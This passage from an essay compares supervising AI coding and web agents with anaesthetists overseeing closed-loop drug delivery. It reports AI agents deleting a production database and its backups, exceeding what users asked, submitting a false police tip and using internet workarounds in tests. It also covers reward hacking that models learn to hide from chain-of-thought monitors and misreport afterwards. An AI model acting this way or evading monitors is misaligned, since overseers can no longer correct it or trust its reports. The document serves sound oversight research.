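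| | Arterial line | Arm cuff |
|---|---|---|
| Give the loop time to correct the pressure | 0.5 min | 4 min |
| Notice, understand and respond | at least 2 min | at least 2 min |
| Wait for the drug to act | 1 to 3 min | 1 to 3 min |
| **Total** | **at least 3.5 to 5.5 min** | **at least 7 to 9 min** |

If ten minutes of low pressure would injure this patient, the anaesthetist has up to 4.5 minutes to spare in the slowest arterial-line case, but only about one minute with a cuff. These margins are rough. The stages can overlap, since an anaesthetist can look for the cause while waiting for the loop. But the two-minute figure is a minimum, and it comes from ordinary care, where clinicians know they have to adjust the drug themselves.

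For an agent, it helps to count changes as well as minutes. An agent that makes *r* changes a minute will make

*r* × (*N* + *U* + *T*)

more changes before the supervisor stops it. At 20 changes a minute, a supervisor who takes two minutes will be 40 changes too late. To stop the agent within five changes, they would have to notice the problem, understand it and press stop in 15 seconds.

In a test environment, the only loss from those 40 changes may be the time it takes to discard them, so *H* is very long. On live systems, a single change can do serious harm. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the PocketOS agent destroyed the database and its backups with a single command to the cloud provider. Two minutes is about 13 times as long as the deletion took. Even someone watching the screen would have had little chance of reading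 the command, recognising the danger and stopping it.

It makes more sense to delay only the actions that are hard to undo than to slow the whole agent down to suit its supervisor, which would remove much of the reason for using one. If the cloud provider delayed every deletion by 24 hours, *H* would rise from nine seconds to a day. Anaesthetists, by contrast, cannot postpone the effect of a drug that is already in the blood.

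Alternatively, the supervisor could approve each risky action, which puts a human back in the loop for those steps. If 1 change in 100 is hard to undo, an agent making 20 changes a minute would ask for approval about once every five minutes. That rate may be manageable, but the approach depends on software that can recognise risky actions, and the PocketOS command might have looked like a routine repair.

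Supervisors can also take far longer than minutes to notice a problem. One of the four incidents in Anthropic's September assessment took place in January 2026, and the company found it in August. No time budget for stopping an agent can work if its supervisor learns of the problem that late.

### When the signal adapts to the monitor

The bispectral index (BIS), which is calculated from a patient's brain waves, can be wrong, but the brain waves do not change because an anaesthetist relies on them, and nothing trains the brain to produce a reassuring number. The closest medical parallel to an AI agent trained to produce reassuring output is that some insulin users announce invented meals to get more insulin.

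Training can have this effect on an AI model. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and this *chain of thought* is one of the most useful things to monitor. *CoT Monitoring*, an OpenAI paper from March 2025, found that GPT-4o could detect reward hacking by a stronger model, o3-mini, by reading its chain of thought. This could be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and outputs. The obvious next step is to penalise the model in training whenever its reasoning mentions a shortcut.

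An example with invented numbers shows how this can go wrong. Suppose a model earns 1 point for each task that appears to succeed. Honest attempts succeed 60% of the time and shortcuts 90%. A monitor deducts 0.5 points whenever the model's reasoning mentions a shortcut.

| What the model does | Average score without the penalty | Average score with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Works honestly | 0.6 | 0.6 |
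| Takes a shortcut and mentions it | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Takes a shortcut without mentioning it | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. The penalty makes honest work score better than an open shortcut, so it could improve a model that rarely takes shortcuts silently. But silent shortcuts now score best, and a model will tend to learn them with longer training. In OpenAI's experiments, agents behaved better after light training against the monitor, but after heavier training they still took shortcuts and no longer revealed them in their reasoning.

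Google reported a similar result in October 2026. In one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally covered a model's written reasoning (Dragan and Popa, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, 2026). The run was small and did not contribute to any model that Google released. During training, language about shortcuts in the reasoning fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4% (Google, *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, 2026, quoted in Cheng, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, 2026).

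Someone who saw only the first figure might think that the model had become more honest. But features of its solutions that are associated with shortcuts became 26% more common. If the number of shortcuts rose by the same proportion, every 100 at the start became 126 by the end:

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
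| **Total** | **100** | **126** |

On this estimate, silent shortcuts roughly quadrupled, while open ones fell by only about 10%. The frequency of certain terms fell much more, by 61%, so the model may have been mentioning some shortcuts more briefly. A monitor that read only the reasoning and recognised every mention of a shortcut would have missed about one shortcut in nine at the start and more than one in three at the end.

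In a similar Google run where the scoring process no longer had access to the model's reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This makes the penalty the likely cause, although two small runs can't show how large the effect would be in a leading model. Training favoured text that avoided the penalty, which is enough to make the text a worse guide to behaviour, even if the model didn't know anyone was watching or intend to deceive them. Dragan and Popa cite the result as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

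Avoiding that penalty may not be enough. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, a 2026 replication with openly available models, used another common training penalty, which discourages a model from drifting too far from its original behaviour. A model trained this way learned to take shortcuts while its reasoning described solving the problem properly. The penalty may have preserved the original model's style of describing honest work even as its actions changed. In other cases the reasoning contains nothing suspicious. According to *Why do models task game*, models that misreport their work often write only that they will now summarise what they have done.

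*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a report from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI models are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026).

However, the models may also need less catching. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. The number of shortcuts that a reasoning monitor misses depends on both rates:

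tasks × share with a shortcut × share of shortcuts not mentioned.

Suppose the share of tasks in which the model took a shortcut fell from 10% to 2%, while the share of shortcuts it didn't mention in its reasoning rose as it did in Google's run. In 1,000 tasks, the monitor would miss about 7 shortcuts instead of 11. Supervision would be less reliable, but the user would still be better off. A check that doesn't depend on the model's reasoning is valuable because a low count of detected shortcuts could mean either that the model has stopped taking them or that it has stopped mentioning them.

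### What software makes easier

Supervisors of AI agents also have tools that no anaesthetist has. Software can record every command an agent runs, and other software can search the records afterwards. In its September assessment, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts of its models' work for signs of internet access. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that this first scan flagged. Reading them at one minute each would take a person working 2,000 hours a year about 77 years. The search found the four known incidents again, and no others as serious.

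Such a search can miss problems. Anthropic's original scan covered roughly 141,000 transcripts but left out a group that also had internet access, which is why the January incident went unnoticed until August. The reviewer was also a Claude model, so it may share some weaknesses with the models it was checking. Two monitors that each miss 20% of problems will together miss 4% if their mistakes are independent, but still 20% if they make the same mistakes. A second monitor is therefore most useful when it works differently from the first, for example by checking the finished files while the first reads the reasoning.

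Monitoring can also happen while the agent works. According to AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), a monitor that detects worrying behaviour can trigger an automatic safeguard or human review. In a test environment, the safeguard can pause the agent until someone is free to look. Nothing gets worse during the pause, so the supervisor's speed matters much less. When an anaesthetist stops a pump, however, the operation and the patient's illness continue.

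A programmer can save a copy of an AI agent's test environment, go back to the moment before an override and let the agent continue without it. This could show what would have happened without the override, which the medical trials could not show. The agent may act differently each time, so this would take many repetitions, but they are inexpensive. Researchers can also run the same tasks with and without a supervisor, which would have been unethical in anaesthesia.

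Reversal is the most valuable of these tools when it works. Programmers routinely keep earlier versions of their code and can restore them in seconds. But the agent must not be able to remove the means of reversing its actions. PocketOS had backups, but the command that deleted its database also deleted them.

Most of these advantages are weaker on live websites. A log can still record exactly which form an agent submitted, but the user can't copy an airline's booking system to replay the task, or pause other customers trying to buy the same seat. Some purchases can be cancelled within a day, but an email can't be unsent once someone has read it.

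## Do people who supervise AI agents behave as these clinicians and patients do?

They do in several ways. Users of a coding agent check fewer of its actions in advance as they gain experience, and people who have approved dozens of harmless commands usually approve a dangerous one too. Doctors who get advice from a language model reject some of its mistakes, but often accept a mistake that seems to have a source.

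Nearly all the figures on agents come from Anthropic and concern its own product, Claude Code, a coding agent that runs commands and edits files on the user's computer. Other developers do not appear to have published comparable data. But researchers have planted errors and counted how many people caught them, which nobody seems to have done with a closed-loop drug system.

### From approving to watching

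Until August 2026, Claude Code by default asked the user before it ran a command or changed a file, which kept a human in the loop. Users could also turn on full auto-approval, which put them on the loop, able only to watch and interrupt.

A February 2026 study by Anthropic examined how people used these settings. New users turned on full auto-approval in about 20% of their sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Among users with 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Anthropic notes, in text reprinted in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), that some of the difference may come from people changing the default to suit their preferences as they get to know the product.

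The closest medical result comes from the French trial in which anaesthetists looked at the monitor less often when a loop gave the drug. The investigators decided which anaesthetists used the loop, but Claude Code users decide for themselves when to stop approving each step, and they may do so mainly on tasks where little can go wrong.

Experienced users also interrupt the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users, according to Blockchain News. A turn is the work the agent does between two messages from the user. The higher rate may mean that experienced users watch for trouble instead of approving every step. It could also arise just because more of them use auto-approval. Users on auto-approval have to interrupt the agent to stop it, while those who approve each action can stop it by refusing.

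An example with invented rates shows how large this effect could be. Suppose that users at every level of experience interrupt 21% of turns when auto-approval is on and 1% when it is off. If sessions have similar numbers of turns, the totals are

new users: 0.2 × 21% + 0.8 × 1% = 5%

experienced users: 0.4 × 21% + 0.6 × 1% = 9%.

These match the published figures, although nobody in the example became more watchful. To rule this out, Anthropic would have to publish the interruption rate separately for each setting. These rates, like the override counts from operating theatres, would still not show whether intervening did any good.

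### A dangerous command among routine ones

The best evidence on approval comes from an experiment in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous commands never ran. The testers knew someone was evaluating them but not what the study measured.

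They refused the dangerous command 13.6% of the time. Anthropic also put the same commands through *auto mode*, in which a separate AI model checks the agent's riskier actions and blocks those it judges dangerous. The published totals imply these results:

| | Automatic check blocked it | Automatic check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
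| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

This gives an estimate of how much a person adds to a machine, which the anaesthesia and insulin trials could not measure. The automatic check alone stopped 937 commands, or 89.0%. Requiring approval from both the check and the tester would have stopped 943, or 89.6%, so the testers added about half a percentage point. In practice they might have added less, because people may read a command less carefully when they know that software has already screened it.

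The testers were also a poor backup for the software check because they tended to miss the same commands it did. They refused about 15% of the commands that the check blocked but only 5% of those it allowed.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This looks like the decline in attention that psychologists find when people keep watch for a long time. But careless testers may also be overrepresented in the later figure, because those who approved everything quickly would have got through more requests.

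The participants were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a programmer whose company depends on the code. But they knew they were in a study, which usually makes people more careful. Anthropic published the result a week before it began making auto mode the default, and it had a commercial interest in showing that fewer interruptions are safe. The gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large for these factors to explain easily, but the exact figures may not hold for ordinary users.

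Ignoring an alarm is the nearest medical counterpart to approving an agent's request without checking it. In the Los Angeles survey, 36% of people with automated insulin delivery said they often or always ignored alarms. An approval request is safer than an alarm in one way, because the agent waits if nobody answers, while a patient whose pump has stopped continues to go without insulin. But people may click "yes" just because it is the quickest way to get back to work.

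### Refusing plans and approving commands

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, according to Anthropic. An earlier post, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gives 93% and uses the term "approval fatigue" for when people stop paying close attention. A high approval rate alone doesn't show that users have stopped paying close attention, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of commands if only 1 in 1,000 were dangerous. The planted commands are much better evidence, because a careful reviewer should have refused all of them.

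The same users are far more selective about plans, rejecting 39% of those Claude presents for approval. Many of these rejections are probably requests for changes, not signs that the user has caught a mistake. The contrast still makes sense, because users know what they want the software to do and can easily tell when a plan is wrong. To judge a single command, they may need to know what it would delete, which other systems depend on the files, and whether a backup exists.

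Two medical results resemble this. Clinicians declined 47% of the fluid software's suggestions, mostly because they had their own reasons for thinking the patient did not need fluid. Insulin users improved their glucose control when they told the pump about meals it could not detect. In all three cases, people intervened when they had information the machine lacked, although neither the fluid study nor the Claude Code data show how often they were right.

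Users also avoid requests for approval. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks turned off. Trainee anaesthetists who widened alarm limits to stop the noise did much the same. These changes spare supervisors many pointless interruptions, but the next serious problem may not produce a warning.

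### When software does the approving

Auto mode replaces most approval requests with the automatic check. Reading files and editing them within the project need no check, which concentrates on actions that could do more damage. If the check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. In one long session at Anthropic, Claude tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 containers (isolated units that run software) and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. The check flagged the commands before they ran.

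The check is less reliable on real mistakes than on planted ones. In Anthropic's earlier tests, it missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than its user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could be about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks Claude to "clean up" proposed changes has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

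A person would often do better on these cases because they know what they meant. Anthropic says auto mode should not replace careful human review of critical systems, and that someone who actually checks every action may lose some protection by switching to it. The experiment suggests that few people check that carefully.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. In a model's grading, 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions involved serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because people may choose manual approval for their riskiest work, as Anthropic advises. Those sessions would then look worse even if manual approval made them safer. Closed-loop medicine has no counterpart to the automatic approver in auto mode. Dose limits also work without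 anyone's attention, but they apply a fixed number, whatever the anaesthetist intended.

### Doctors with faulty advice

Language models can mislead people who have more training than most users of AI agents. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They each worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. One group received advice without errors, while the other received some advice to which the researchers had added clinically serious mistakes.

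Doctors who could see the flawed advice scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning, according to NEJM Clinician. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT. If the other 30% were unaffected, the advice lowered the scores of those who read it by about 1.4 times the difference between the groups' average scores (1/0.7).

In the trial, a course on AI did not protect these doctors from bad advice. We can't tell whether they would have done better alone, because the comparison group received perfect advice and no group worked without ChatGPT.

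In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) recorded what 46 dermatology doctors from 21 countries thought before they saw a model's advice. Each doctor answered 16 questions. After each answer, the doctor saw the model's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could then change their own answer. The researchers did not plant the model's errors.

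Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones, so the advice helped overall. The risk becomes clearer when the cases are divided by whether the doctor thought that at least one source supported the model:

| | Source seemed to support the model | No source seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| Model right, doctor wrong at first: doctor corrected the answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
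| Model wrong, doctor right at first: doctor kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Trusting answers with a good source was a reasonable habit. On questions that three doctors had rated, the model was right 92.9% of the time when most of them saw a supporting source and 65.8% when they did not. But the habit failed when a source seemed to support a wrong answer. The sign people use to decide whether to trust the machine was also misleading in the anaesthesia case where a BIS monitor picked up a heartbeat, because the monitor showed adequate signal quality while its number was wrong.

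The numbers of wrong answers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not assign the sources at random, so questions with a misleading source may have been harder in other ways. Doctors already persuaded by an answer may also have been more willing to see support for it, although the instructions asked them to judge the answer and its support separately.

In this study, doctors who had been right resisted the model's wrong advice 65% of the time. When the model was right and the doctor had been wrong, the doctor failed to correct the answer 36% of the time. The override data on closed loops lack these figures.

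A trial with pathologists had a more reassuring result, though the software was an image model, not a language model. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that the displayed prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and that adopting it harmed the pathologist's reading in 12 of those 120 (10%). The dermatology figure is not directly comparable, because it covers only cases in which the doctor had first been right. The pathology result suggests that people can often reject the errors of a machine that is rarely wrong, at least when they examine the same slide themselves.

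### The false police tip

Anthropic's October 2026 report on unintended actions includes a case that no supervisor stopped. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, was working on an automated assignment to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Claude filled in the tip form and indicated that it might have information about a case (Anderson, 2026, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*).

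CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the police about the tip on 7 October. This was 81 days later, including the time taken to find the tip and report it. The police had not known about it, but they found it in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached investigators. An ordinary spam filter had prevented the harm before anyone knew of the problem.

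The failure began with the first of the supervisor's five tasks, setting the target and the conditions. The assignment let Claude choose its own tasks on live websites, with a browser that could submit forms. If the browser had let Claude fill in forms but not submit them, the mistake would have been harmless even with nobody watching.

The second failure was not noticing the problem, and it lasted much longer. The supervisor could hardly have taken over in time, because sending a form takes only a moment and they would have had to recognise the danger beforehand. Better alarms might have shortened the 81 days, but only a check before submission could have prevented the tip.

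According to *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026), Anthropic found most of the cases in its report by searching records afterwards. It began reviewing transcripts in July, first from cybersecurity tests and later from other runs with internet access. It discovered one of the more serious cybersecurity incidents in August only because it was gathering transcripts to share with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

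Anthropic has switched off live internet access in its internal evaluations until it confirms that new monitoring software works reliably. The software blocked every case in the report, but the company already knew about those cases. The report also gives no total for the incidents or the transcripts searched, so readers cannot tell how often Claude does such things or what share of them the reviewers found. The insulin recalls also don't show how often failures happen or what share of them were found.

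The person harmed has no counterpart in closed-loop medicine. A drug loop acts on a patient in the supervisor's care or on the supervisor's own body, and a patient in trouble eventually shows signs of it. The Philadelphia police did not know they were dealing with an AI model, and Anthropic was not monitoring the police website.

### Work that nobody can watch in full

Continuous watching also becomes harder as agents take on longer tasks. METR measures this with a *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes half the time. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, researchers first estimate how long each task takes a human expert, then fit a curve to the model's successes and failures. A simple version of the curve gives the chance of success on a task of length *t* as

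1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*),

where *h* is the time horizon and *b* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half.

METR estimated a time horizon of nearly five hours for one model, Claude Opus 4.5, according to The Decoder. Models have improved since then. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that the abilities that matter for AI research are improving fast and becoming harder to measure. A time horizon measures how much skilled human work a task represents, not how long the agent runs. If an agent did 30 hours' worth of work in two hours, someone following all of it would have to take in 15 hours of skilled work every hour.

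Anaesthetists do not have this problem, because a closed loop cannot shorten a three-hour operation to ten minutes and the patient's body limits how fast anything useful can happen.

Checking the finished work is quicker than watching, but it takes time too. Suppose a proper review takes a tenth of the time an expert would need to do the task, or 3 hours for a 30-hour task. Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, according to Anthropic's economic research. If they spent all that time reviewing, they could check six or seven such tasks a week. If the tasks became ten times longer, each review would take 30 hours, and they could not finish one in a week.

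The supervisor cannot skip the review, because half of the tasks at the time horizon fail. Shorter tasks fail less often, but with *b* set to 1 for illustration, a model with a 30-hour horizon would still fail about 1 in 11 tasks that take an expert 3 hours. The supervisor has to find these failures, even though most would be wrong or unfinished work rather than dangerous actions.

Most use of agents was far below this limit at the start of 2026. The typical Claude Code turn lasted about 45 seconds, according to a summary of Anthropic's February study on the notes site jc-aiwiki. People can easily watch a turn that short. The longest turns, roughly the top 1 in 1,000, grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. Watching therefore fails first on long tasks, where an agent has the most time to build on an early mistake.

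### Good judgement or complacency?

On a favourable reading of the Claude Code data, experienced users have learned where their attention is useful. They examine the plan, let the agent handle routine steps and interrupt when something looks wrong. An agent runs so many commands that approving each one would use up attention they need for the result. Anthropic adds that its models could handle more freedom than users give them, but it bases this partly on METR's results, which measure whether a model can complete a task. Those results don't measure whether it will respect restrictions along the way, which the model that sent the false tip failed to do even though it was able to fill in the form.

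Users may instead have grown complacent because most of their sessions ended well. A programmer who works for a year without trouble gets little practice at spotting dangerous commands and many reasons to stop looking for them. The longest turns grew steadily longer, with no jump when new models came out. This could mean that people were gradually learning what the agent does well or getting used to not checking.

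The planted commands support the second reading for approval requests. They say little about users who let the agent run and watch from a distance, because every tester was answering requests. The two readings make different predictions about those users:

| What to measure | If users have learned where to look | If users have become complacent |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors during auto-approved work | Experienced users catch at least as many as new users | Experienced users catch fewer |
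| Tasks on auto-approval | Mostly easy to undo | Easy and hard to undo alike |
| What the agent would have done without an interruption | Often something harmful or useless | Usually nothing worse |
| Interruptions within each setting | Rise with experience | Stay the same or fall |

Developers could get the last of these from their existing logs, and the third by replaying saved tasks without the interruption. The first is the most informative but needs a new experiment, in which volunteers agree that false errors may appear in their real work at random times over several months. As in Anthropic's study, the researchers would change only what the user sees, so a missed error would do no damage.

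The experiment should follow the same people as they gain experience. Comparing beginners with veterans is not enough, because people who had a bad accident may have stopped using the tool, and the remaining veterans would then be luckier or more careful than average. The experiment should also record how often users interrupt harmless work, since someone who stops the agent every minute will catch many errors without showing much judgement.

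Such a study would need about 850 people in each group to distinguish a catch rate of 13.6% from one of 18.6% with reasonable confidence, if each person saw one planted error. A large AI developer has far more users than that. Anthropic's analysis of Claude Code use, for example, covered about 235,000 people. Anaesthesia researchers would struggle to recruit 60 specialists per group for the equivalent simulator study.
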